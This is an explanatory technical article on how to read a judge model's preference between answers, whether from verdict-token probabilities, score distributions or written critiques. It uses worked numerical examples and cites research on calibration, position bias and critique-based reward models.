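# Verdict Tokens and Written Critiques: Two Ways to Read a Judge Model's Preference

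## Judge models and the two ways to read their preference

A judge model is a language model that compares or scores answers, usually ones written by other language models. This practice is also called "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. It developed because human raters are slow and expensive, and because many chatbot requests, such as one for a travel blog post, have no answer key for a program to check against.

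A judge model can show its preference in its verdict token and in its critique. The verdict token is the short output that states the judgment, such as "A", "Yes" or a score of 7. The critique is the text giving the judge's reasons. A readout is any rule that turns this output into a preference between answers.

Developers use the result in evaluation, where a judge compares two systems over a set of questions and the share of wins becomes a benchmark score. They also use judges to label preference data, the records of which of two answers is better, and then train on those labels much as they would on human ones. Judges can also take part in training directly by supplying the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers and shifts towards those that earn a higher score. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point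 out that feedback from a model cuts the cost of human labelling but carries its own biases, such as sensitivity to the order of the answers and a preference for the judge's own writing. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, offers the rule of thumb that human labels are noisy with little bias, while model labels have little noise and a lot of bias. Noise tends to average out over a large dataset, but bias remains and the model in training learns it.

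### Tokens, scores and pairs

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable token. In sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different critiques and sometimes different verdicts. Lambert mentions that a common way to get steadier ratings is to set the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. A chain of thought is text in which the model works through a problem step by step before answering.

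A scalar reward model produces no text. It passes the language model's internal representation of the last token through one added layer that outputs a single number. Developers train it on pairs of answers so that the better answer gets the higher number. A generative reward model keeps the ordinary text output, and the judgment it generates serves as the reward. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, also lists semi-scalar designs, which have one output for a number and another for a critique.

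Whether scalar or generative models judge better seems to depend on size. Lambert writes that generative judges tend to score below other reward models on reward-model benchmarks. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that scalar models are ahead at 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but that generative models improve much more between 7 and 32 billion. Only generative judges produce a verdict token and a critique to read.

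A judge model can compare two answers and choose one, or score a single answer on its own. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so ten systems require 45 comparisons per question but only ten separate scores. However, separate scores can miss small differences between good answers, and they are likely to change more than comparisons do when a different model is the judge. Two separate scores still give a preference for the higher-scoring answer, but they produce more ties than direct comparisons.

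### One comparison in three formats

Take an invented case. The question is how long a train journey lasts if the train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 16:05. Answer A reads "1 hour 25 minutes." Answer B reads "From 14:40 to 16:00 is 1 hour 20 minutes, and 5 more minutes make 1 hour 35 minutes." Answer A is right. Answer B shows its working and slips in the last addition. A judge might report its preference like this:

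| Format | What the judge writes |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | A |
| Critique, then verdict | From 14:40 to 16:00 is 80 minutes, and 5 more make 85, which is 1 hour 25 minutes. Answer A gives this time. Answer B sets out its steps but adds them up wrongly. Verdict: A |
| Verdict, then critique | Verdict: A. Answer A gives the correct time, while answer B makes a mistake in its final addition. |

All three outputs name the same winner, and the two critiques make much the same point. The outputs differ in the text that comes before the letter. The verdict-only format gives a direct verdict, which is based on the question, the two answers and the judge's instructions. When the critique comes first, the judge's own arithmetic also precedes the letter and can change the letter's probability.

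When the verdict comes first, the judge writes the letter before any of its reasons, so the critique can only justify a verdict already given. Deleting the critique, or rewriting it in favour of answer B, would not change the letter. If the sampling step had happened to pick "B", the model would have continued from a text that declares B the winner, and a likely continuation would be praise for answer B, perhaps for showing its working. A critique written after the verdict can still be accurate, even though it played no part in producing that verdict. The computation that favoured A may well have registered the slip in the addition, and the critique may then describe the slip correctly.

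When a judge model writes its critique before its verdict, the critique can influence the verdict, but it may not. The model may already favor one answer before it starts the critique, then write a critique that fits that preference.

A judge model does not always follow the format its prompt asks for. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 judged two answers to a question about the total price of some books. The correct total was $280, but one answer gave $115 and the other $295. The prompt told GPT-4 to explain before giving its verdict, but it began by declaring the $295 answer correct. It then worked out the three subtotals correctly, as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295. When given the question alone, it answered $280. Zheng and colleagues attribute the mistake to the answers GPT-4 was shown, which could have pulled its sum towards $295 even if it had not opened with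 a verdict. Although this is only one example, it shows that a reader has to check where the verdict appears in the actual output.

Reasoning models complicate this distinction because they can write a long chain of thought before the visible reply. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one mode without such reasoning and two with it. A judge that returns only "A" in either reasoning mode has written a critique before its verdict, even if the user never sees it.

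### Agreement, stability and reasons

People who call a judge "reliable" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

Researchers usually test a readout by checking whether it agrees with people. Zheng and colleagues define agreement as the chance that a randomly chosen judge and a randomly chosen person give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. On first-turn questions, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts matched those of human experts 85% of the time, and the experts matched one another 81% of the time. Those figures exclude ties. When ties are included, and verdicts that flipped when the answers were swapped are counted as ties, GPT-4's agreement with the experts falls to 66% and the experts' agreement with one another falls to 63%. The judge was a 2023 model, and the experts were mostly graduate students.

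An agreement score also depends on the answers in the test set. For *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained creative-writing judges of two kinds, "Answer-Only" judges that output A or B directly and "Thinking" judges that reason first. The Thinking judges were more accurate on a fixed test set, but when the judges were used as the source of rewards, the Answer-Only judges produced the better writing model in seven of eight matched settings. Both comparisons used a larger judge model trained on Reddit votes as the reference, not direct human judgments, and the two kinds of judge also differed in their training method. Still, the reversal is a reason not to choose a training judge on test accuracy alone.

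Stability is separate from accuracy. A readout is stable if it keeps the same preference when something irrelevant changes, most obviously the order of the two answers. In one case from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and preferred whichever came first. Some researchers build this check into the accuracy figure. For one of its benchmarks, *ConsistRM* (2026) counts a judgment as correct only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders. Stability alone is weak evidence that a judge is good, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would also keep its preference whenever the order was swapped.

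A direct verdict gives no reasons for the judge's decision. A critique does, and Zheng and colleagues count this as one of the two main benefits of judge models, along with low cost. But the reasons it gives may not be the real ones. In the etiquette case, GPT-4 judged the same two answers in both orders. Both critiques praised the winning answer for being more detailed, and neither mentioned position, the only thing that had changed. Faithfulness is the degree to which a critique reports the factors that caused the verdict, and a critique can be unfaithful even if every sentence sounds reasonable. A verdict can also match the human label for bad reasons.

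### From a judge prompt to trained judges

In Constitutional AI, an early and influential use of judge models that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compared two answers against a written principle, and developers read only the verdict token. Lambert explains that with earlier models, the developer could end the prompt with "The answer is:" and check whether the token A or the token B had the higher probability. He adds that developers now more commonly let the model explain its reasoning and then select an answer.

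Much of that change goes back to the prompt that Zheng and colleagues wrote for MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in areas such as writing, mathematics and coding. The prompt tells the judge to be impartial, to consider qualities such as accuracy, depth and creativity, and to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The judge compares the answers, writes a short explanation, and then gives its verdict as A, B, or C (for a tie) in double square brackets. The brackets let a program find the letter and use it for the benchmark score, while the explanation remains available to read. A second version of the prompt asks for an explanation of a single answer's quality, followed by a score from 1 to 10. Other benchmarks, such as AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench, adopted the idea of using a model as judge.

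The judges in this early work were general chatbots. Researchers then trained models specifically to judge, such as Prometheus and Auto-J, though Lambert finds few documented training recipes that use them. He thinks most developers don't need to train their own judge because the leading general models are already trained extensively for the task. Researchers have continued to train specialized judges, and *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) groups the newer ones into reasoning reward models such as RM-R1 and JudgeLRM, which reason before the verdict; rubric-based models, which first generate a list of criteria; and judges that can call outside tools.

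Training of this kind often rewards only the outcome. Raychev and colleagues, for instance, rewarded their Thinking judges for correct verdicts, whether or not the reasoning was sound. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) tries to supervise the evaluation as well. Its judge proposes a rubric and then gives a verdict. During training, a teacher version of the same model sees an expert's rubric, with the favoured answer marked for each criterion, and the judge learns from the teacher's evaluation.

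Large developers now use generative judges in their main training runs. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses a judge that reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then gives each a helpfulness score and the pair a ranking score. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) keeps this scheme and has the judge compare every pair of answers sampled for a prompt. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes a judge at the online retailer Shopee that fills in fields for the type of judgment, the rubric and the evaluation before giving a final label. The model in training gets a reward of 1 if the label rates its answer at least as good as a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek has dropped scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the model in training also judges the answers, guided by rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its other skills.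 In NVIDIA's and Shopee's designs, the critique can affect the reward only through the scores or label that follow it.

Other current systems use judges that write very little text. The judge in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reads one answer and one criterion and outputs yes, part or no. The reward is a weighted sum over the criteria. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, instructs its judge to return only a whole number from 0 to 4 for each criterion. *Autorubric* (2026) produces both an explanation and a score for each criterion, and uses the scores as the reward.

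General-purpose judges still dominate evaluation in at least one high-stakes field, healthcare. Of the 49 studies covered by *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 36 used GPT-family models as judges, and 43 used judges with no medical specialisation. The review warns that a GPT judge will give good marks to GPT-written clinical text containing errors that GPT models tend to miss.

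A similar worry arises when one judge both trains a model and grades it. In *MatrixReward* (2026), the same Qwen model supplies the training reward and scores all four benchmarks, so a quirk in its preferences could raise both the reward and the reported result. The Autorubric researchers tried to check for this problem by having a different judge grade new answers from the model before and after training. The result was in the same direction as the original, but they call it inconclusive because both the answers and the judge had changed.

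## Reading the preference from the verdict or score token

When a judge model writes "A", it has usually given some probability to "B" as well, and a developer who reads only the letter loses that information. The judgment distribution is the full set of probabilities that the judge gives to its possible verdict tokens. A developer who reads this distribution can tell a close verdict from a near-certain one, and can often break a tie between two answers that both received a 7.

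### From logits to a preference between two answers

Token probabilities start out as raw numbers called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(token) = exp(z / T) / (sum of exp(z / T) over the whole vocabulary)

Here z is a token's logit and T is the temperature. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains that a low temperature makes the distribution more peaked and a high one flattens it.

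Suppose the judge in the train example gives "A" a logit of 5.0 and "B" a logit of 3.9. At a temperature of 1, "A" is exp(1.1), or about three times, as probable as "B". The usual way to express this is the renormalised pairwise probability, which ignores every token except the two labels:

P(A preferred) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

With a ratio of three to one, this gives 0.75. The log-odds put the same information on another scale:

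log-odds = ln(p(A) / p(B)) = (z of A − z of B) / T

The log-odds are about 1.1 here. Zero means no preference, and a negative value means the judge prefers B. The sum over the vocabulary cancels out, so computing the log-odds takes only the two logits and the temperature. Log-odds also spread out probabilities near 0 and 1. For example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 have log-odds of 4.6 and 6.9.

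The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), turns log-odds back into a probability. It also appears in the Bradley–Terry model, the standard way to connect scalar rewards with preferences. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) write the probability that one answer beats another as the sigmoid of the gap between their rewards. A developer who applies this model to a judge can therefore treat the judge's log-odds as a reward gap.

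### Scoring one answer by its "Yes" probability

A judge can also score a single answer. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained models to read a problem and a proposed solution, then answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The probability of "Yes" becomes the score:

score = p(Yes | problem, solution, question)

They used the score to choose the best of several candidate solutions. If five candidates all received a "Yes", the verdicts alone would leave them tied, but the probability of "Yes" for each could still rank them.

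*Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) divides the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The result is close to the undivided "Yes" probability when the judge puts almost all its probability on those two words. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "No" has 0.10, the undivided score is 0.30 and the divided score is 0.75.

Gulati and Wunder also compared a judge's plain yes-or-no verdict with the probability it assigned to "Yes." They had three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters solve mathematics problems and then judge their own solutions. They scored each method by the chance that it rated a random correct solution above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Qwen2.5's plain verdict scored 0.582, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, while its "Yes" probability scored 0.873. In the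 other five combinations of model and dataset, the probability beat the plain verdict by at least 0.14. The judges were small models checking mathematics, so the size of the gain may not carry over to preferences between chatbot answers.

### Comparing two score distributions

On a scale from 1 to 9, the judgment distribution for each answer has nine probabilities, one for each score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares several rules for turning two such distributions into a preference. In the table below, both answers have probability 0.55 on a score of 7. The remaining 0.45 is on 8 for answer 1 and on 6 for answer 2.

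| Readout | Definition | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | The most probable score | 7 | 7 | Tie |
| Mean | Each score times its probability, added up | 7.45 | 6.55 | Answer 1, by 0.90 |
| Risk-averse mean | The mean minus a penalty for possible low scores | 7.12 | 6.18 | Answer 1, by 0.94 |
| Probability of superiority | Chance that answer 1 scores higher, minus the chance that it scores lower | – | – | Answer 1, at 0.6975 |

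Greedy decoding returns the most probable score, so a developer who reads only the printed scores sees a 7 for both answers. The remaining probability lies mostly above 7 for answer 1 and mostly below 7 for answer 2, and the other three readouts reflect this difference.

The probability of superiority is calculated by drawing one score for each answer independently, then subtracting the chance that answer 2 scores higher from the chance that answer 1 does. Answer 1 wins with 8 against 7 (0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475), 8 against 6 (0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025) and 7 against 6 (0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475), for a total of 0.6975. The remaining 0.3025 is the chance of two 7s. Answer 2 can never win, so the result is 0.6975 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is an even match.

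The penalty in the risk-averse mean is the lower semi-deviation, which counts only scores below the mean:

penalty = √(sum of p(k) × (mean − k)² over all scores k below the mean)

For answer 1, the only score below 7.45 is 7, so the penalty is √(0.55 × 0.45²), or about 0.33. The penalties barely matter in this example, but they matter much more when an answer has a small chance of a terrible score. Suppose one answer is certain to get a 7 and another has a probability of 0.9 on 8 and 0.1 on 1. The second has a higher mode and a higher mean (7.3), but its risk-averse mean is only 5.3, so that readout ranks the first answer higher. This could suit a developer who worries about rare but serious faults.

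Taking the mean treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 7 to 8, although the judge was given no such instruction. The probability of superiority needs only the order of the scores, but it can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose the first of three answers is equally likely to score 2, 4 or 9, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. The first beats the second in five of the nine possible draws, the second beats the third in five of nine, and the third beats the first in five of nine, while all three have a mean of 5.

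The mean has a longer history than the other two alternatives to the mode. In 2023, Liu and colleagues introduced G-Eval, which grades generated text by weighting each score by its probability and adding up the results. Wang and colleagues list G-Eval among several earlier works that noted the mean's benefits but did not test it against the mode. Their own tests mostly favour the mean, largely because the mode produces so many ties. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with a labelled winner, the mode tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

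When a judge scores both answers in one reply, it writes the first score before the second, so the second depends on the first and the two can't be treated as the independent draws described above. To recover the full joint distribution, a developer would have to insert each possible first score in turn and read the second-score probabilities after each. Wang and colleagues avoid these extra steps by keeping only the most probable first score, which discards any uncertainty about that score.

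### When the probabilities miss the verdict

These formulas depend on a program finding the right tokens in the right place. One verdict can have several spellings, since "Yes", "YES" and " yes" with a leading space may all be separate tokens. Gulati and Wunder therefore add up the probabilities of all spellings of each verdict before they renormalise. Matching too loosely brings in unrelated words: in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3, 765 tokens match a loose rule for "NO", including " not" and " November". In Gulati and Wunder's tests, though, the choice between loose and exact matching changed the ranking measure by at most 0.0011.

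Scores can also take up more than one token. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used a Qwen judge to rate the coherence of answers from 0 to 100. A check of the output before scoring showed that the judge wrote its scores one digit at a time. Reading only the first token would have turned an 85 into an 8, and the paper's minimum coherence score would then have rejected every answer without raising an error. On a scale from 1 to 10, if a judge splits numbers into digits, its worst score (1) and its best (10) start with the same token.

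They switched to constrained decoding, in which the program allows only tokens that fit a required format. This produced complete scores, but most were round numbers. The tendency toward round numbers may also explain why a finer scale does not reliably prevent ties. When Wang and colleagues moved from a 9-point scale to a 99-point one, ties between modes fell from 35% to 24% for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 17% to 20% for GPT-4o.

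The verdict doesn't always come first, either. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) warns that the first token may begin a preliminary comment. Wang and colleagues look for the position the prompt's format specifies. If they cannot find it, they use the last position where verdict tokens have more than half the probability. When an open model is asked for a direct verdict, they can avoid this search by starting the reply themselves, for example with "Rating A:", so that the next token has to be the score.

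Even at the right token position, much of the probability may lie outside the permitted labels. Suppose "A" has 0.30, "B" has 0.10 and all other tokens together have 0.60. Renormalising gives A a probability of 0.75, the same as if A had started with 0.75 and B with 0.25, and the log-odds are also the same. But in the first case the judge was more likely to write something else than either label, perhaps "Both", "Neither" or the opening of a refusal. The developer can catch this by recording the total probability on the labels, here 0.40, next to the preference.

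Constrained decoding can hide the problem completely, because it removes the forbidden tokens and renormalises the probabilities before anyone sees them. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) instead computed the probabilities in a separate pass with the constraint switched off. The lost probability can be small. Gulati and Wunder looked for "Yes" and "No" among the 20 most probable tokens, and for every combination of model and dataset, both were missing in at most 7 of 4,883 cases. Their prompt was designed to get one of those two words, and a looser prompt could do much worse.

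A judge may also favour a label letter, whichever answer carries it. If this bias adds 0.4 to the log-odds of "A", a judge with no preference between the two answers will give A a probability of 0.60. In the usual layout the first answer is always A, so a preference for the letter looks the same as a preference for the first position. A developer can tell the two apart by swapping the letters while leaving the answers where they are.

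Another option is to score each candidate by the probability of its own text instead of a letter that stands for it. *JET* (2026) does this token by token, normalizing over the whole vocabulary. This suits short answers to a question with fixed alternatives. It would work badly for two long chatbot replies, because a text's probability falls with length, and a common phrase can be more probable than a better one.

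### What a forced choice means when the judge is indifferent

A prompt that allows only "A" or "B" produces a winner even if the judge has no preference. If the probabilities are 0.501 for "A" and 0.499 for "B", greedy decoding returns "A" every time, just as it would if the probability of "A" were 0.99. Repeated sampling would return each letter about half the time, which would at least show that the choice was close.

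A pairwise probability of 0.5 is ambiguous. The judge may rate the two answers as equally good and stay near 0.5 however the developer words the instructions. Or it may have no stable preference, giving A 0.95 under one wording and 0.05 under another, which also averages to 0.5. A single prompt would then be misleading, because 0.95 looks like a clear preference. To distinguish the two cases, the developer has to change the wording and see whether the probability moves, since rerunning the same prompt produces roughly the same distribution each time.

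A value of 0.5 can even mean that the program found no verdict. Gulati and Wunder assign 0.5 if neither "Yes" nor "No" appears among the tokens they can see, and Wang and colleagues record a tie if they cannot find a valid verdict in a comparison. For separate scores, Wang and colleagues fall back on the lowest score, 1, so a formatting failure is recorded as a very bad mark. These fallbacks need to be counted separately, or they will look like real judgments.

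A simple check is to show the judge the same answer as both A and B. Because the answers are identical, any deviation from a probability of 0.5 comes from the letter or the position. If A gets 0.60 on identical answers, then 0.60 on a real pair is no evidence that answer A is better.

Wang and colleagues compared scales with two, three and five options and found that the two-option scale, the only one without a tie, did best overall. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote a critique first, adding a tie option lowered its agreement with the RewardBench labels from 74.2% to 73.2%. Those labels always name a winner and a tie earns half a point, so a judge that leans even slightly one way scores better on average by guessing than by declaring a tie. But the squared error, which a judge minimizes by reporting its uncertainty accurately, also got worse, rising from 0.187 to 0.222. A forced choice seems to do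 less harm when the developer reads the probabilities, because the judge can still express a near-tie by splitting its probability between the letters.

### Why a probability is not a strength of preference

The number is the probability that the judge writes a certain token, so 0.95 for A doesn't necessarily mean that A is much better, nor 0.60 that it is only slightly better. If two answers are identical apart from one typo, a good judge should give the clean one a probability close to 1, although few readers would care much about the difference. A judge may also stay near 0.5 when it can't determine which of two medical answers is right, even if the wrong one would be dangerous.

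The Bradley–Terry model assumes a link between probability and a gap in reward. Developers fit a scalar reward model so that this link holds as well as possible for human choices, but nobody has done this for the "A" and "B" tokens of a general chatbot used as a judge without further training. Even in a fitted model, a large gap mainly means that people consistently choose the same answer, as they might do almost unanimously in the case of the typo.

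The effect of temperature makes the numbers look even less like a measurement of quality. Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds, so the 0.75 from the train example becomes 0.90 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 0.63 at a temperature of 2. The winner and everything the judge has computed about the two answers stay the same. Temperature also shifts the mean of a score distribution, and that shift can change the winner.

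Many judges also give probabilities close to 0 or 1. In Gulati and Wunder's six combinations of model and dataset, between 68% and 96% of the "Yes" scores were at most 0.02 or at least 0.98. The order of these scores still helped to separate right solutions from wrong ones, but their size added little information. Gulati and Wunder use only the order, so they don't need the judge to be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. A developer who wants 0.9 to mean "right nine times out of ten" has to check the scores against labelled examples. Even then, the score would give only the chance that the verdict is right and wouldn't measure how much better the winning answer is.

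Changes in the probability can be informative even when its absolute size is not. Zang and colleagues compare a reward model's confidence in the preferred answer before and after changes such as typos in the question or a different answer style. If confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the model still picks the right answer, so its accuracy is unchanged, but a slightly larger disturbance could flip its choice. The same comparison would work for a judge's verdict token, as long as the temperature and labels stay fixed.

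### Who can read the probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can read the whole distribution over tokens. For commercial models, the provider decides whether users can see token probabilities. OpenAI's API reference, *Create chat completion*, states that support for request settings can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's developer guide for the current generation, says that developers must remove the settings that request token probabilities unless they set reasoning effort to "none".

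GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so neither can return token probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have it. The readout is therefore unavailable for OpenAI's most capable model, and much of the evidence on judgment distributions comes from models that are now old or small, such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. Even if Astra returned token probabilities, they would be for a verdict reached after hidden reasoning, which are different from the probabilities for a direct verdict.

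A setting that the documentation allows may still fail in practice. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum active until March 2026, users reported problems with several GPT-5 models that had reasoning switched off. One found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the token they had written, but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. Another later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but not from GPT-5.4 mini. These reports are about older models, and OpenAI may since have fixed the fault.

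The chosen token's probability may not be enough to determine the preference, so the alternatives' probabilities matter too. If greedy decoding returns "A" with probability 0.30, the probability of "B" could be anywhere from almost 0 to 0.30, so the renormalised preference for A could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.

Limits on how many alternative tokens are returned matter less for two labels than for a long scale. Gulati and Wunder found that a cap of 20 tokens made almost no difference to their "Yes" scores. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* describes a cap of five for ChatGPT in mid-2025, too few to cover every score from 1 to 9. At that time, Google's Gemini returned no token probabilities. Access can change with each model, so developers need to check the current documentation for the model and settings they plan to use.

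A developer without access to token probabilities can estimate them by asking the judge the same question many times and counting the verdicts, since the frequencies roughly match the probabilities. This is slow and imprecise. If the true probability of "A" is 0.75, 20 runs will typically miss it by about 10 percentage points, and it takes about 75 runs to halve that error. OpenAI also tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on, so they cannot choose the sampling temperature. A reasoning model also writes a new chain of thought on each run, so the count reflects differences in the reasoning as well as any uncertainty in the final token.

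## Reading the preference from a written critique

When a judge writes a critique before its verdict, the probability of the verdict token depends on that particular critique. If the judge writes a new critique of the same two answers, it may reach the opposite verdict. A developer therefore has to decide whether to rely on one critique, combine several, or ignore the verdict token and infer the preference from the text.

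### Four ways to read the same judge

The simplest method is to parse the verdict. The judge writes one critique, and a program finds the letter or score at the end, as in MT-Bench. The verdict can also be an ordinary sentence, such as Wu's example, "Response 1 is better than Response 2." Either way, the developer learns which answer won but not how close the decision was.

A developer with access to token probabilities can record the probability of the verdict token after one critique. Zhang and colleagues, who scored solutions by the probability of "Yes", also trained a version of their model that first checks the solution in writing. The score is then

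score = p(Yes | problem, solution, critique, question)

The formulas for direct verdicts, including renormalisation and log-odds, still apply here. The only change is that the probability is now also conditioned on the critique.

Zhang and colleagues go one step further and sample K critiques of the same solution, then average the scores:

average score = (1 / K) × (sum of p(Yes | problem, solution, critique i, question) for i = 1 to K)

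They call this majority voting, although it averages probabilities and doesn't count votes. Their usual K is 32.

In the last option, the developer removes the verdict from the critique and gives the remaining text to a second reader, either a person or another model, who decides which answer the text favours.

| Readout | What the developer records | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Parsed verdict | "A" | The one critique the judge wrote |
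| Probability after one critique | p(A), for example 0.98 | The same critique |
| Average over critiques | Mean p(A) over K critiques | The range of critiques the judge tends to write, and the sampling temperature |
| Second reader | The answer that the text favours | The wording of the critique, and how the second reader weighs its points |

### Averaging over critiques

The average has a precise meaning. Let x be everything the judge reads before it starts writing, which includes the instructions, the question and both answers. The probability that the judge ends up choosing A is

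p(A | x) = sum over critiques c of p(c | x) × p(A | x, c)

Here p(c | x) is the probability that the judge writes critique c, and p(A | x, c) is the probability of "A" given that critique. There are too many possible critiques to compute the sum exactly. But sampling produces critiques in proportion to p(c | x), so the unweighted mean of p(A | x, c) over a sample estimates the sum.

Suppose that in the train example, 60% of the judge's critiques redo the addition and lead to a probability of 0.98 for A. The other 40% admire answer B's working, overlook the slip, and lead to 0.03. The average is

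0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.03 = 0.588 + 0.012 = 0.60

A developer who samples one critique sees either 0.98 or 0.03, both of which look like near certainty, even though the judge's average is 0.60. A different judge might reach 0.60 after every critique it writes. The developer could measure that judge's preference from one critique, but would learn very little about the first judge's preference that way.

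For the judge with divided critiques, an average over ten of them will typically miss 0.60 by about 0.15, and an average over 32 by about 0.08. Greedy decoding doesn't help, because it makes the judge write the same critique every time, so the developer always gets 0.98 or always gets 0.03. That critique may not even belong to the larger group. The sampling temperature changes how often each kind of critique appears, so an average is valid only for the temperature that produced it.

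The developer also needs to average the probabilities, not their log-odds, to match the formula. The log-odds for 0.98 and 0.03 are about 3.9 and −3.5. Their weighted mean is 0.94, which converts back to a probability of 0.72, whereas the weighted mean of the probabilities is 0.60.

The divided judge also shows why a probability taken after one critique can be badly calibrated. Suppose the critiques split this way on many pairs, and A is the right answer in 60% of them. Which critique the judge writes for a given pair is random and unrelated to which answer is right. A is therefore right in about 60% of the runs that report 0.98 and about 60% of those that report 0.03, so only the average of 0.60 is calibrated on these pairs. The average also has a lower expected squared error whichever answer is right, 0.16 instead of 0.38 if it is A and 0.36 instead of 0.58 if it is B.

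However, averaging can make the judge less accurate on some pairs. If B is the better answer, a single critique favors it 40% of the time, but an average over many critiques almost always favors A.

Two examples from Zhang and colleagues seem to illustrate the two kinds of case. In the first, a solution to a word problem about streaming subscriptions overlooks the word "each". The average score is 0.0015, so nearly every critique must have ended in a confident "No". In the second, a solution to an algebra problem gives a constant as −23/2 instead of −13. The printed critique identifies this mistake and ends in "No", yet the average score is 0.438. That average could come from 32 nearly certain verdicts, 14 of them "Yes", or from 32 uncertain ones, so a developer should keep the individual scores as well as their mean.

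### Why a direct verdict need not match the average

A direct verdict does not already contain the average, even though p(A | x) appears on the left of the formula without any critique. This is because x includes the instructions, and a prompt for a direct verdict has different ones. For example, Zhang and colleagues' critique version puts the instruction "Let's verify step by step" and the critique between the solution and the yes-or-no question. They also train the two versions on different examples, so the models differ too.

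A developer could keep the prompt the same and force an early verdict by starting the judge's reply with "Verdict:". This would give p(A | x, no critique), which is one term in the sum. If the judge almost always writes a critique without this prefix, the term has almost no weight in the sum, and under the rules of probability the other terms don't constrain its value.

The two numbers can easily differ in practice, because a critique lets the judge work through the problem in writing. In the train example, a judge giving a direct verdict has to detect the wrong addition without writing any of it down. It might give answer A only 0.55 this way, but 0.98 after every critique that works out 80 plus 5. The direct verdict can also be more accurate, if the critiques introduce an error that it avoided. A difference between the two numbers is therefore not evidence of a bug or of too few samples.

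### Reward models that read their own critiques

Some reward models write a critique but have no verdict token at all. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, kept the ordinary text output of a language model and added the layer that a scalar reward model uses to produce a number. The model reads the user's prompt and one answer, writes a critique, and then computes

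reward = r(prompt, answer, critique)

The preference between two answers is the difference between their rewards. The model critiques each answer without seeing the other. The added layer receives both the answer and its critique, so it can in principle give a bad answer a low reward even if the critique is favorable.

Training takes three steps. The model first learns to imitate critiques written by a much larger one, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. It then writes its own critiques of the training answers, and these replace the larger model's. Finally, the added layer learns to score answers using the model's own critiques. When Ankner and colleagues skipped the replacement step, accuracy on RewardBench fell by 5.60 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.03 points for the 70-billion-parameter one, even though the larger model's critiques were presumably better. The added layer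 had apparently learned to interpret the larger model's critiques, so it scored answers less accurately when given the model's own.

*MM-RLHF* (2025), which trains reward models for images as well as text, computes its reward from the same three inputs. But its scoring layer is trained on critiques based on annotators' reasons and receives the model's own critiques only after training. This resembles the arrangement that did worse for Ankner and colleagues, though their result covers only text.

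In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024), a separate model writes the critiques, so the reward depends on the choice of that model. Without critiques, a reward model built on LLaMA-7B chose the better answer in 55% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs. This rose to 75% with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo but fell to 43% with critiques from the small LLaMA2-7B-Chat. On the chat pairs, however, the small model's critiques raised accuracy from 20% to 57%. These models are old, and the reasoning figures are safer to rely on because the 20% chat baseline is far below the 50% expected from guessing.

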